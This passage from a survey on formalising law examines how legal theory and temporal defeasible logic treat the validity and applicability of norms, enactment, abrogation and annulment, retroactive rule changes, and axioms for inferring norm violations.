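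Navarro, Orunesu and colleagues (2004), in *Applicability of Legal Norms*, describe a common thesis that judges must apply all and only the valid norms that cover the case. They reject both parts of this thesis, holding that judges need not always apply every such norm and may sometimes apply others.

### A valid norm that judges have no duty to use

The argument against "all" is that a norm can be valid and cover a case although judges have no duty to use it. Carpentier's main example is the French Penal Code:

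1. The French Parliament passed a new Penal Code in 1992, and from then on the code belonged to French law.
2. The wording of the code covered crimes committed in 1993.
3. The code became applicable only on 1 March 1994, so judges who tried those crimes in 1993 had no duty to use it.
4. Therefore, validity and coverage together are not sufficient for a duty to use a norm.

Carpentier supports the first premise by noting that a legislature can repeal a statute before it starts to operate, which it could not do if the statute did not yet belong to the law. The second premise is easier to dispute, since one could say that the code covered only crimes tried from March 1994 onwards.

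Such waiting periods are common. Carpentier treats them as part of what Bulygin called the gap between a norm's internal and external times. Bulygin's internal time therefore seems to be the period in which judges must use the norm, whereas Akinkunmi and Babalola's concerns the agent's action.

A norm can also stop being applicable while it still belongs to a body of law. In 2013, in *United States v. Windsor*, the US Supreme Court struck down a section of a 1996 statute that defined marriage, for federal purposes, as the union of a man and a woman. Officials could no longer apply the section. But the Court has no power to repeal statutes, and Congress had not repealed the section when Carpentier was writing, so on his account it still belonged to US law.

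### Norms from other countries and other times

The argument against "only" is shorter:

1. The rules on choice of law sometimes oblige a French judge to decide a dispute under, say, Italian law.
2. The Italian norm does not belong to French law.
3. Therefore, validity in the judge's own system is not necessary for a duty to use a norm.

Sartor regards the second premise as mainly a matter of terminology. One can distinguish the law of France, which excludes the Italian norm, from the law in France, which includes every norm that binds French judges. The choice has practical consequences for a program because the Italian parliament, not the French one, can amend the norm. If a formaliser copies the Italian norm into the set of French norms, someone has to update the copy whenever Italian law changes, even though French law has not changed.

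Repealed norms are another example. Suppose the marketplace repeals the 48-hour rule at the end of December but provides that it still governs payments acknowledged before then. A tribunal that hears a dispute about such a payment in February must use a rule that is no longer in the rulebook.

The thesis fails whether it requires a norm to be valid at the time of the event or at the time of the judgment. The time of the event fits the seller's case, because the rule was valid when the acknowledgement arrived, but the time of the judgment does not. The reverse is true of a criminal statute that reduces a penalty. Under a principle that Carpentier mentions, courts apply a more lenient statute even to crimes committed before its enactment, when it was not yet valid. Neither date fits the Italian norm.

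### Is a norm that nobody must use still a norm?

Carpentier accepts the argument from foreign and repealed law but has doubts about the one from the Penal Code. Suppose parliament passes a ban on vaping in public places that starts next year. Until then, nobody has to stop vaping and no official can enforce the ban. Carpentier calls the ban's status in the meantime "naked membership" and wonders whether anything more than a text belongs to the law yet. The philosopher Kenneth Himma similarly argues that statutes the US Supreme Court has struck down have, for practical purposes, lost their status as law, even if they stay on the books.

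Carpentier then gives several reasons to keep the distinction. A statute that is not yet applicable can already create duties for officials. If a French statute needs government decrees before it can operate, the government must issue them within a reasonable time, and people can sue the state if it does not.

Membership also affects what happens when a legal obstacle to a norm is removed. If the US Supreme Court overruled *Windsor* while the section was still on the books, the section would become applicable again without a vote in Congress. A norm that has been removed from the system must be enacted again. In January 1999, the French Constitutional Council struck down a requirement that lists of candidates in regional elections contain equal numbers of men and women. A constitutional amendment removed the obstacle that July, but Parliament still had to pass a new statute to bring the requirement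 back, which it did in June 2000.

Carpentier's last reason is more speculative. He imagines that parliament enacts a smoking ban on 23 October 2017 that takes effect on 1 January 2018. He suggests that in November a smoker already has some reason to stop, though smoking is still permitted. He admits that this doesn't work for norms that grant permissions or rights, or for statutes that a court has struck down. The decree and election-list examples are stronger because they don't depend on any theory of reasons.

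Carpentier keeps the distinction between validity and applicability but links the two by default. Judges must apply the norms that belong to their system unless another norm postpones or prevents their application. He adds that a system in which most valid norms were inapplicable would be chaotic.

### Rodríguez and Navarro

Jorge Rodríguez and Navarro were among the authors who rejected the common thesis in 2004. In a 2021 book, however, Rodríguez argues that internal and external applicability always coincide. In his view, if a norm covers a case, judges must use it to justify their decision, and if judges must use a norm, that is because it covers the case. Navarro offers counterexamples to both claims.

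A norm can cover a case even though a judge need not, or must not, decide the case by it. A higher court may be free to ignore a precedent it set, while a lower court has to follow it. Article 79 of the Argentine Penal Code covers everyone who kills another person, but judges must not impose its penalty on someone who killed in self-defence. In a state of siege, the government may suspend certain constitutional rights. Rodríguez responds that the norms granting suspended rights, like statutes not yet in operation, do not cover the cases in question.

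Navarro tests this answer on a former Argentine rule that couples could not divorce within three years of marrying. In 2013, a court in Bariloche held that the rule was inapplicable to one couple and granted them a divorce. If one of them remarried and again wanted a divorce within three years, that person would have to go back to court and challenge the rule again. This would be unnecessary if the court had narrowed the rule to exclude these two people. The example is therefore evidence against an exception for the people, but Rodríguez could say that the court made an exception only for that marriage.

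Conversely, judges sometimes have to use norms in cases those norms do not cover. For example, barter is not sale, but the Argentine Civil Code provides that the rules on sale apply to barter wherever the rules on barter are silent. Rodríguez objects that a rule about sales cannot by itself justify a decision about a barter. Navarro agrees, but thinks the judge can combine that rule with the provision on barter, without inventing an extended rule that covers both contracts.

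Navarro's most resilient argument is a regress. If judges must apply a norm, some other norm imposes that duty. The Argentine Civil Code, for example, begins with an article that requires judges to decide cases by the applicable laws. If judges must apply this article too, a further norm must require it, and the chain has to stop somewhere. The last norm regulates what judges do, but no further norm obliges them to apply it, so it is internally applicable without being externally applicable. Redrawing the boundaries of the other norms does not remove this example, though the example affects only the foundations of the system and not ordinary disputes.

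Rodríguez and Navarro also disagree about mistakes of fact. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, a jury convicts Dmitri of murdering his father, although he did not do it. Rodríguez says the law on murder covers the case as the trial established it. Navarro says the court applied the law wrongly because the law did not cover what Dmitri did. A program that works from a record of events can check only whether a norm covers the recorded facts, so it can make the same mistake as the jury if the record is wrong.

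Navarro concludes that much of the dispute depends on how large a unit we call a norm. If every article of a code is a norm, the exceptions and starting dates are in other norms, so we often need external applicability to tell whether a norm that covers a case has to be used. If a norm includes all its exceptions and dates, a norm that covers a case will nearly always have to be used. A formaliser faces the same choice. Small norms seem better for a program that has to keep up with legislation, because they match the text that the legislature amends. If the marketplace suspends all its delivery rules during a strike, the program can add one suspension instead of rewriting every rule.

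### Norms made in the wrong way

On Bulygin's account, a statute that infringes a constitutional right is invalid and does not belong to the system, but it can still be applicable because judges may have a duty to use it. Chahuán Zedan objects that this leaves out the most important part of the explanation, which is how the system checks whether norms were made properly.

In some countries, only a special court can rule on whether a statute is constitutional. Ordinary judges must apply the statute until that court removes it, even if they think it is unconstitutional. In others, any judge can refuse to apply it, but the refusal affects only the case at hand. Chahuán Zedan accepts that applicability is a useful concept here, but calling an irregular statute "applicable" does not explain why it has legal effects.

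Legal theorists disagree on how to classify such statutes. Carpentier reports that Moreso and Navarro consider an unconstitutional statute never valid, though it may be applicable until a court strikes it down. Carpentier thinks that it is valid until someone repeals it. He argues that their view makes it hard to explain the possible return of the section struck down in *Windsor*, because a statute that had never belonged to the system could not simply be reinstated.

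A formaliser has to decide whether "valid" means that a norm meets every requirement for making norms, or that a competent authority has issued it and nobody has removed it. The second test is safer for an ordinary agent in a country with a special constitutional court, because an agent using the first might disregard a tax law it considered unconstitutional and get its owner fined.

### Why one "valid" flag is not enough

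Suppose a program marks each norm as valid or invalid and tells a judge to use a norm exactly when it is valid. It will get several of the cases above wrong:

| Norm and case | Is the norm in the judge's system? | Does it cover the case? | Must the judge use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 48-hour rule, for Monday's order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The new French Penal Code, for a crime tried in 1993 | Yes | Yes | No |
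| An Italian norm, for a dispute that French law refers to Italian law | No | Yes | Yes |
| The repealed 48-hour rule, for an order acknowledged before the repeal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Argentine rules on sale, for a point that the rules on barter leave open | Yes | No | Yes |

The flag is wrong for the Penal Code, the Italian norm and the repealed rule. If the program also checks whether the norm covers the case, it is also wrong about the barter.

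Redefining the flag to mean "use this norm now" doesn't work either, because whether to use a norm depends on the case as well as on the norm and the date. On the same day in February, the tribunal must use the repealed 48-hour rule for an order acknowledged in December and must not use it for one acknowledged in January. Whether to use a norm can also depend on the court, as the example of precedent shows.

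Carpentier's default suggests a better design. In the notation of the event calculus, one could write:

```
mustUse(J, N, C, T)  ←  member(N, T), covers(N, C),
                        not excluded(J, N, C, T)

mustUse(J, N, C, T)  ←  referred(J, N, C, T)
```

By the first rule, judge J must use norm N for case C at time T if N belongs to the system and covers the case, unless something excludes it, such as a future starting date, a suspension or a court ruling. The second rule deals with norms that judges must use under the system's own norms even though they do not belong to the system or do not cover the case, like the Italian norm and the rules on sale. The programmer still has to derive `excluded` and `referred` from the system's norms and decide what happens when those norms conflict.

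The seller's agent needs much the same information, for instance to work out whether a repealed rule still governs an order acknowledged before the repeal.

### Force, efficacy and applicability as three times

Researchers in temporal defeasible logic use some of the same words differently. In a 2007 paper on norm modifications, Governatori and colleagues call the time of a provision's conditions its efficacy, the time of its effects its applicability, and the time of the rule as a whole its force. Efficacy in this sense does not depend on whether people obey the rule.

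Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), assign the names differently. Force is the time when a norm is usable, effectiveness is the time when it produces its legal effects, and application is the time when the conditions of its applicability hold. Di Bello's imaginary law on social benefits makes the difference easy to see:

| Part of the law | Period | Name in 2007 | Name in 2008 |
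|---|---|---|---|
| The rule as a whole | From 1 January 2007 | Force | Force |
| The requirements that people must have met | 1975 to 1980 | Efficacy | Application |
| The effects | From 2020 | Applicability | Effectiveness |

A reader who takes "applicability" from one paper and "application" from the other to mean the same thing will be wrong by decades.

Being in force also differs from membership, since a rule can belong to a legal system before it is in force. The 2007 logic therefore has a further time for membership, and r : t@t′ means that rule r exists in the system as it stands at t′ and is in force at t. A rule in the new French Penal Code would exist in the system from 1992 but be in force only from March 1994. To answer a query, the program first selects the rules that exist in the system at the chosen time, then keeps those in force at the time of the derivation. In such a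 logic, t′ matches validity better than the time of force does.

"Applicability" therefore has at least these meanings:

| Literature | What "applicability" or "application" means | In the case of Monday's order |
|---|---|---|
| Work that follows the 1999 paper | When a norm's condition must hold for its effect to follow | The acknowledgement must arrive, and once is enough |
| Legal theory, internal applicability | The norm covers the case | The 48-hour rule covers this order |
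| Legal theory, external applicability | A judge has a legal duty to use the norm | The tribunal must decide the dispute by the 48-hour rule |
| Temporal defeasible logic, 2007 paper | The time of the norm's effects | The 48 hours from 10:00 on Monday |
| Temporal defeasible logic, 2008 paper | The time when the norm's conditions hold | 10:00 on Monday |

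## How enactment, repeal and annulment change which norms are valid

A legislature can add, change or remove norms, so a program that computes validity needs a history of these changes. The series of versions described in the previous section, which Governatori and colleagues call a normative system, provides this history. Each version is derived from the one before it. If a provision modifies the law, the new version includes that change; otherwise, everything carries over.

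### Two clocks

Suppose a legislature decides in 2007 that, from 2009, people can no longer retire at 60, and a new government removes this norm in 2008. Under the 2007 version of the law, the norm would be in force in 2009, but under the 2008 version it never comes into force.

Answering the question therefore requires both dates in the notation r : t@t′. The first, t, is the date the question is about, here 2009. The second, t′, is the viewpoint, which determines which version of the law is used to answer it.

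The provisions that change the law are norms too. The logic represents them as meta-rules, whose conclusion is itself a rule. A meta-rule can have conditions, and it can do more than add or remove rules. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, the tax rate in Italy is 30%, but a later provision sets it at 25% for residents of Emilia-Romagna. This derogation adds the regional rule and a second rule that stops the general one from producing the 30% rate in that region.

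Meta-rules can also conflict. If one provision annuls a rule and another rewrites it for the same date and in the same version, they cannot both succeed. The program then needs a priority between them, as it does for any other conflicting defeasible rules.

### A law enacted in 2001 and removed in 2005

Suppose a law enacted in 2001 exempts homeowners from a property tax, starting in the year they install solar panels. Maria installs panels in 2003. If parliament abrogates the law in 2005, the law ends from then on, but its past effects remain. If the constitutional court annuls it in 2005 instead, the annulment also cancels its past effects.

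Governatori and Rotolo represent both kinds of removal by giving the law a new content:

| Event | Content of the law | For which dates | In which versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | install ⇒ exempt | From 2001 | From 2001 |
| Abrogation | Void | From 2005 | From 2005 |
| Annulment | Empty | From 2001 | From 2005 |

A void rule still exists but has no condition or conclusion, so nothing follows from it, whereas an empty rule means that there is no rule. Abrogation adds (r : ⊥) : 2005@2005, and annulment adds (r : ∅) : 2001@2005.

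To find out whether Maria is exempt, the program selects the rules by viewpoint and date, as before, then searches them for an undefeated rule whose condition holds and whose conclusion is "exempt".

From the viewpoint of 2004, the law is present because the 2001 version contained it and nothing has changed it since. It is in force in 2003, Maria installs her panels that year, and no rule opposes the exemption, so she is exempt in 2003. The exemption persists, and nothing in the 2004 version ends it, so from this viewpoint she will also be exempt in 2006.

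From the viewpoint of 2006, after an abrogation, the law has its original content for 2001 to 2004 and is void from 2005. Maria is therefore exempt in 2003, and her exemption carries forward to 2006. A neighbour who installs panels in 2006 gets no exemption.

After an annulment, the 2006 version contains no such law for any date. The search for a rule that applies in 2003 therefore fails, so there is no exemption to carry forward to 2006.

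| Viewpoint | Exempt in 2003? | Exempt in 2006? |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Yes | Yes |
| 2006, after abrogation | Yes | Yes |
| 2006, after annulment | No | No |

The last column also depends on the norm's effect. If the exemption covered only the year of installation, Maria would not be exempt in 2006, whatever the viewpoint.

Annulment changes only what later versions of the law contain about earlier years, so the 2004 version stays the same. A tax official who sent Maria no bill in 2004 followed the law as it then stood, and a program can confirm this by querying the 2004 version.

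On this account, later versions of the legal system still contain an abrogated law, but only for dates before its abrogation. Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2021) therefore say in *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision* that a norm abrogated in 2012 is still in the legal system in 2013, when a court applies it to facts from 2011. On the legal theorists' account in the previous section, a repealed norm has left the system, and another norm requires the court to apply it. The court reaches the same decision on both accounts, but a program has to store the old norm differently for each.

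### When the type of removal decides a case

Tamargo and colleagues apply the logic to an Italian act of July 2008, which suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister and a few other office-holders during their term. In their hypothetical case, a prime minister is accused of taking bribes at the beginning of 2006. Italian law bars punishment after a certain time, but time during which proceedings are suspended does not count.

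If parliament abrogates the act on 1 January 2011, the time limit at that point includes only the period from the beginning of 2006 to July 2008, about two and a half years. If the constitutional court annuls the act on the same day, all five years count, as if the act had never existed. Annulling the prime minister's privilege could therefore help the prime minister, because more of the time limit would have run out.

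In practice, abrogation can end some of a norm's effects and leave others in place. Governatori and Rotolo imagine a 2006 norm that classes anyone with an income below 5,000 euros as needy, and another that gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature abrogates the first norm retroactively, lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. Jurists may argue that someone who earns 4,000 euros should keep the house but should not get the medical aid. The indirect effect, the right to the house, then has to survive, while the direct effect, the status of needy person, has to end. A program cannot derive this from the word "abrogated" alone, so someone has to specify which effects survive.

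### Effects that rest on other effects

Annulment is harder to compute when other norms depend on the annulled one. Suppose homeowners exempt from the property tax get a green badge, and people with a green badge may park for free. People over 70 may also park for free, and Maria is 71.

After the annulment, Maria should lose the exemption and the badge but keep the free parking, which she has because of her age. A program that carries conclusions over from one version to the next drops the exemption, because the rule behind it no longer exists. But it wrongly keeps the badge, because nobody has annulled the badge rule and its condition held when the program applied it.

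The 2007 logic blocked the carrying over of conclusions in general terms and left the details open. Governatori and Rotolo supply them by letting the annulment travel along the same chain as the effects:

1. The program marks the exemption as annulled.
2. For each rule that relies on a marked effect, it adds a copy that passes on the mark, so the badge becomes marked, and then the free parking.
3. A mark blocks the effect it is attached to.
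4. If an effect also has an independent ground, as the parking does, a further rule with priority removes the mark.

The program has to add several rules for every rule in the chain. This could require a lot of computation for an old statute on which hundreds of others depend. Governatori and colleagues had already warned of a serious computational problem when there are many such chains.

### Why belief revision was not enough

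This formal machinery would be unnecessary if an existing theory of change could model enactment, repeal and annulment. The obvious candidate is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM represents a set of beliefs, or a legal code, as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. It defines three operations: expansion adds a sentence, contraction removes one, and revision adds one while keeping the set consistent.

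Some AGM principles suit the law well. One is that a revision must always accept the new sentence. This is doubtful for beliefs, since new information can be wrong, but Tamargo and colleagues find it reasonable for a newly enacted norm.

Governatori and Rotolo tried several ways of using these ideas for abrogation and annulment, without representing time. The most direct removes a conclusion and generates a new code from those that remain. Suppose the code requires people with a high income to pay the top tax rate, and Nino has a high income. The conclusions are that Nino has a high income and that the top rate applies. If the first is removed to correct the evidence about Nino, only the second remains, and the new code changes the tax law by applying the top rate regardless of income.

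The method uses only the consequences of the norms, not which norm produced each one, so it also removes too much. If Maria could park for free both because of her badge and because of her age, removing every consequence of the badge would remove her free parking too.

Another approach leaves all the rules in place and adds exceptions that block their effects. This works well for derogations like the one for Emilia-Romagna. It also gives the right conclusions for an annulment, but the annulled norm is still in the code.

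One can also delete the unwanted rule directly from the list of rules. This works for annulment but not for abrogation, because once the solar-panel law is deleted, nothing supports Maria's exemption. The program could calculate beforehand which conclusions should survive and add them back as separate statements. Governatori and Rotolo consider this possible and do not rule out fixes for the other problems.

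Governatori and Rotolo's main objection to AGM concerns retroactivity. Suppose Monday's code contains a single fact. On Tuesday the legislature adds two rules, with effect from Monday, and on Wednesday it removes one of them, also with effect from Monday. The contents of Monday's code then depend on when one asks. AGM describes a sequence of codes, each replacing the last, so it can represent only one version of Monday's code. Returning to Monday, making the change there and replaying everything that happened since would overwrite the earlier version. Governatori and Rotolo conclude that each legal system must contain a sequence of theories, one for each date, so that the model tracks both the date a code applies to and the date from which it is viewed.

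### Rules with intervals

Governatori and Rotolo later joined Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues in an attempt to make belief revision work after all. Their paper, *Temporalised Belief Revision in the Law*, gives every fact an interval in which it holds, and every rule separate intervals for its condition, its effect and the time when it is in force.

In their example, anyone who was unemployed from 1980 to 1983 is exempt from a tax from 1984 to 1986. A certain citizen was unemployed from 1980 to 1985. A new government then revokes the exemption for 1985 and 1986. To add this revocation, the program:

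1. finds every minimal set of sentences that proves an exemption in at least one of those years;
2. picks out the sentences in these sets that have the exemption as their conclusion;
3. cuts 1985 and 1986 out of the interval for the exemption;
4. adds the statement that there is no exemption in 1985 and 1986.

The old rule survives in a shorter form and now gives an exemption only for 1984. The legislature changes its mind twice more, and the same procedure deals with each change:

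| Change | Years in which the citizen is exempt afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 1984, 1985, 1986 |
| Exemption revoked for 1985 and 1986 | 1984 |
| Exemption reinstated for 1985, after a deal with the unions | 1984, 1985 |
| Exemption revoked again for 1985 and 1986 | 1984 |

The method is much simpler than the logic with meta-rules, and it changes the old rule only as much as necessary. But it has at least three weaknesses.

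One problem is that whether the program shortens a rule's interval depends on the facts. It does so only if the rule is used in a proof, which requires the rule's condition to hold. If no citizen is recorded as unemployed when the government revokes the exemption, the program finds no proof, and the old rule keeps its full interval. When someone later records a citizen as unemployed, the program derives both that the citizen is exempt in 1985 and that the citizen is not. The available evidence therefore affects the content of the law, which was Governatori and Rotolo's complaint about AGM.

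The method also cannot express the kind of abrogation in Maria's case, where the law should stop producing new exemptions in 2005 while hers continues. This requires ending the period in which the rule is in force without changing its effects, but the procedure shortens only the effects. The 2017 definition of what follows from a rule does not use the interval in which the rule is in force, and the version that Tamargo and colleagues presented in 2021 has no such interval.

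Each revision replaces the previous set of sentences, so one could determine what the law looked like from an earlier viewpoint only by keeping a copy of every old set. That would bring back the series of versions.

### Norms with an expiry date

Some norms contain their own end date. In Italy, for example, the government can issue emergency decrees that lapse after sixty days unless parliament converts them into ordinary law. In *Changes to Temporary Norms*, Cristani, Olivieri and Rotolo (2017) extend the logic of Governatori and Rotolo to such norms by giving each rule a duration.

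Cristani and colleagues show that a program can translate a temporary norm into the older logic by treating it as a permanent norm with an abrogation already scheduled for its last day. The translation takes time proportional to the size of the theory. It lets a norm's effects continue after the norm ends, which seems right for a building permit granted under an emergency decree. It is less suitable where the emergency was the only reason for the effect, and Cristani and colleagues note that persistent effects may go against what the issuer of a temporary norm wanted.

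Temporary norms also allow changes that make no sense for permanent ones. The legislature can bring the expiry date forward or push it back. In each case, it can keep or cancel the norm's effects in the period between the old date and the new one, which makes four operations. To carry one out, the program creates a copy of the norm that covers only that period and then abrogates or annuls the copy. (The names of the operations are unreliable. "Forward annulment" shortens a norm in one section of the paper and extends it in another.)

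Extending a norm can leave it unclear who may benefit. Suppose a decree lets companies deduct a fixed amount from their monthly taxes for three months, provided they declare their need for it in the first month. After two months, the government extends the decree by another three. Cristani and colleagues think a company that missed the declaration still cannot apply, since the date for declarations has already passed. The companies that declared in time get the deduction for longer. When an Italian region extends a call for project proposals, however, it usually does so because too few people have applied, so new applicants must be able to benefit. A single expiry date cannot represent this difference, so the drafter has to set separate dates for the application deadline and the end of the benefit.

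Annulment can also end a temporary norm early. In another of their examples, a sixty-day decree suspends interest on fines for people who apply online and receive no refusal within thirty days. If the constitutional court annuls the decree before the sixty days are over, both the people whose thirty days have passed and those still waiting lose the benefit.

### Who can change the law

In all these examples, the legislature only had to announce a change for it to happen, but changing a norm also requires institutional power, which other norms confer. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) formalises this with the philosopher John Searle's rules of the form "A counts as B in context C". For example, a group's vote counts as a rule change if the group is the government.

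A change to the rules can affect who may change them next. Ada and Bertrand form a government of two, and a joint vote changes a rule as long as neither of them is a criminal. They enact a rule that anyone found guilty is a criminal, and Bertrand is then found guilty. When the two of them vote to repeal the rule, it stays in force because Bertrand is now a criminal under it.

Retroactive changes make this more complicated. In the longest example that King and colleagues work through, a parliament and a monarch can both change rules with effect from the past:

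| Time | Event | Must the owner paint the fence, as seen from just afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parliament enacts a rule that anyone who builds a fence must paint it white | No fence yet |
| 2 | Someone builds a fence | Yes |
| 3 | The monarch repeals the rule, with effect from time 1 | No |
| 4 | Parliament removes the monarch's power to repeal rules, with effect from time 0 | Yes |

After the last step, the monarch had no power to repeal anything at time 3, so the monarch's repeal was invalid. The rule and the duty to paint the fence both come back without anyone enacting the rule again. Likewise, if the monarch had enacted the fence rule and parliament had retroactively removed the monarch's power to enact rules, the fence rule would disappear.

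A program that computes which norms are valid faces a circular dependency. Whether a change succeeded depends on which rules were active when someone made it, but which rules were active depends on which changes succeeded, including later retroactive ones. The program cannot start at time 0 and work forwards, because an event at time 4 may alter what was true at time 0.

Some changes undermine themselves. Suppose parliament votes to remove its own power to repeal rules, with effect from time 0. If the vote succeeds, parliament never had that power, so the vote fails. But if it fails, parliament did have the power, so the vote should succeed.

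King and colleagues solve the problem by repeated attempts at writing the whole history:

1. Start with an empty history.
2. Write a new history of every version of the rules, using the changes recorded in the previous attempt to decide which rules were active when.
3. Repeat until an attempt comes out the same as the one before it.

In mathematics, such a result is called a fixed point. To guarantee one, King and colleagues let a permitted rule change either happen or not happen in any version that it could still affect. At worst, the only stable history is the one in which no change happens. If several histories are stable, the program chooses one that allows the most changes, comparing any two histories at the first point where they differ. When parliament votes to remove its own power, no stable history contains a successful removal, so the vote has no effect.

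This resolves the circularity elegantly, but it builds in some legal policy, because King and colleagues assume that the latest change prevails and can undo earlier ones. A parliament that withdraws a power retroactively might well want to protect what people did under it in the meantime, and the drafter would have to write that protection into the rules.

A second example shows what can go wrong when the program checks each change separately. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids making people criminals retroactively. King and colleagues model this by blocking any change that would make someone retroactively liable for a tax they did not owe under the previous version. The government then votes to repeal the current tax rule and restore an older, broader one, both with effect from the beginning. The repeal goes through because it creates no new liability in the past, but the restoration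 fails because it would retroactively oblige someone to pay. As a result, the country has no rule about this tax. The government presumably meant the two changes as a package, so the formalism needs a way to make a repeal depend on its replacement.

The framework also cannot yet express a norm that blocks retroactive changes altogether, such as the ban on *ex post facto* laws in the US Constitution. The only way to prevent such changes is to leave out any rule that would permit them. That works while one person writes all the rules, but not if a later legislature can add one that permits retroactive changes.

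### Dates in machine-readable law

A machine-readable statute book has to store the results of all these changes. A start date and an end date for each provision are not enough, because annulment changes what the law contains about years that have already passed. For the solar-panel law, the record needs two periods:

| Entry | Years the text applies to | When this entry was current |
|---|---|---|
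| Original law | 2001 onwards | 2001 to 2004 |
| If abrogated: original law | 2001 to 2004 | 2005 onwards |
| If annulled: no law | 2001 onwards | 2005 onwards |

Databases that keep both periods are called bitemporal. If an editor instead overwrites the first entry in 2005, readers can still use the statute book to answer questions from today's viewpoint. But after an annulment, they can no longer use it to explain why the tax office sent Maria no bill in 2004.

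The same two dates matter when a language model answers legal questions using a statute search. Suppose Maria asks in 2006 whether she was exempt in 2003. A system that always searches the current text will find no exemption and answer no, which is wrong if parliament abrogated the exemption. A system that searches the text as published in 2003 will answer yes, which is wrong if the court annulled the exemption. A test that checks only whether the system finds the text published at the time of the events would detect the first mistake but mark the second as correct.

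## Combining the three to infer that a norm was violated

A program can find the right version of the law and still report a violation that did not happen. Suppose it reports that a robot broke a city's rule to start sweeping after snow falls. The report is false if it never snowed, because the duty never arose. It is also false if the robot still has time to start sweeping, or if the city repealed the rule before the snow fell. To avoid these mistakes, the program must determine when the norm's condition held, what the norm then required and whether the norm was valid.

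Akinkunmi and Babalola combine these answers in a set of axioms for inferring violations. The axioms contain several mistakes. Most are easy to repair, but two raise questions about when a norm has to be valid and how long a program should wait before inferring a violation.

### A relation with five places

Akinkunmi and Babalola represent what a norm requires of an agent in a particular situation as a relation with five places: an agent, an obligation or prohibition, a situation, a time constraint and a norm identifier. For the robot, in slightly tidied notation, this gives

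NormPos(robot, obl(sweep), snowing, and(gt(B, E), le(B, tdisp(E, 4))), Norm001)

Under the time constraint from the section on applicability, the sweeping must begin after the snow stops and within 4 time units. Norm001 is the name of the rule.

They call a fact of this form a normative token. The norm is a rule whose if-part describes a situation and whose then-part is the token it produces. For example, their punctuality rule for teachers applies if a class takes place at a certain venue and the agent has the role of teacher in it. The rule produces a separate token for every teacher and class, all with the same identifier, OB101.

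The situation and the time constraint specify when the norm applies. The agent, the obligation and the deadline in the time constraint specify its effect. The dates of enactment and repeal are stated outside the token, as facts about the identifier. For example, the city enacted Norm001 at time 0 and repealed it at time 15.

### Why each norm has a name

Akinkunmi and Babalola have two main reasons for naming norms. A program can record that the city repealed a rule only if it can refer to the rule, and an agent should be able to find out which rule it broke. A robot that can infer only that it should have been sweeping at time 24 has identified one failure. If it can infer that it broke Norm001, it can look up the rule and plan for the next snowfall.

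Names also let norms refer to each other. Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, formalise a rule that drivers who enter Milan's limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours. A separate exception refers to this rule by name and exempts ambulances. Fornara and colleagues prefer this to adding "unless the vehicle is an ambulance" to the rule itself, because agents may already be reasoning with the rule when somebody rewrites it. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, one norm forbids littering in a plaza, and violating it activates a second norm, which requires the offender to pick up the litter before leaving or pay a fine.

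A formalism can identify a norm even if it puts the condition and the effect on opposite sides of an implication, contrary to what Akinkunmi and Babalola claim. Di Bello's event-calculus program names each article of a law, and Governatori and colleagues label each defeasible rule. However, the conclusion may not include the rule's name. If two rules can both start the fluent `obl(seller, supply(o))`, the fluent does not show which of them did. Adding the rule's name to the fluent would solve this without removing the implication.

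Their claim that this kind of violation inference is new also needs qualifying. According to *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, an earlier logic numbered the norms and attached the number to each violation, although it could not represent several violations of the same norm. Fornara and colleagues describe a 2010 system by Álvarez-Napagao and others in which a norm generates instances that agents can fulfil or violate. Akinkunmi and Babalola's main addition is the situation, which lets a program report that the robot broke Norm001 with regard to a particular snowfall.

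### The axioms applied to a snowfall

In condensed notation, the axioms for validity and for obligations are:

```
validWrt(N, S)    ←  enactAt(N, T), T ≤ begin(S),
                     not repealed(N, T, end(S))

conform(A, N, S)  ←  normPos(A, obl(X), S, C, N),
                     validWrt(N, S), done(A, X, S, C)

violate(A, N, S)  ←  normPos(A, obl(X), S, C, N),
                     validWrt(N, S), not done(A, X, S, C)
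```

Here `repealed(N, T1, T2)` means that someone repealed norm N between T1 and T2, inclusive. `done(A, X, S, C)` means that agent A performed an action of type X at a time that satisfies constraint C relative to situation S. For a prohibition, `done` and `not done` are swapped.

A norm is therefore valid with respect to a situation if the legislature enacted it by the time the situation began and had not repealed it by the time the situation ended. The axiom also works for a norm that the city repeals and later enacts again under the same name, because it requires only one enactment before the situation with no repeal between that enactment and the situation's end.

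Suppose the city enacts Norm001 at time 0, snow falls from 10 to 20, and the program treats the snowfall as a single event. If nobody repeals Norm001 from 0 to 20, it is valid with respect to the snowfall, because the city enacted it before the snow began (0 ≤ 10).

The program checks that the robot starts sweeping after the snow ends at 20 and no later than 4 units afterwards, at 24. If the robot starts at 23, both conditions hold, so `done` succeeds and the robot has conformed. If it starts at 25, the second condition fails. No other sweeping satisfies the constraint, so the robot has violated the rule.

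A repeal at 15 falls between 0 and 20, so the rule is not valid with respect to this snowfall. The program then derives neither conformance nor violation, whatever the robot does. A repeal at 22 falls outside that period, so the rule is still valid with respect to the snowfall and the duty remains.

| Repeal | Robot starts at | Valid for this snowfall? | Start in time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
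| None | 23 | Yes | Yes | Conformed |
| None | 25 | Yes | No | Violated |
| At 15 | 23 or 25 | No | Makes no difference | Neither |
| At 22 | 23 | Yes | Yes | Conformed |
| At 22 | 25 | Yes | No | Violated |

### When the norm has to be valid

The last row conflicts with Akinkunmi and Babalola's introduction, where they ask whether the norm was valid "as at the time the violation took place". The robot cannot have violated the rule before 24, and the city has repealed it by then, so there is no violation by this test. When they present the axioms, however, they ask whether the rule was valid when the condition held, and the axiom uses that test. Their notation cannot express the test in the introduction, because `violate` has no argument for the time of the violation.

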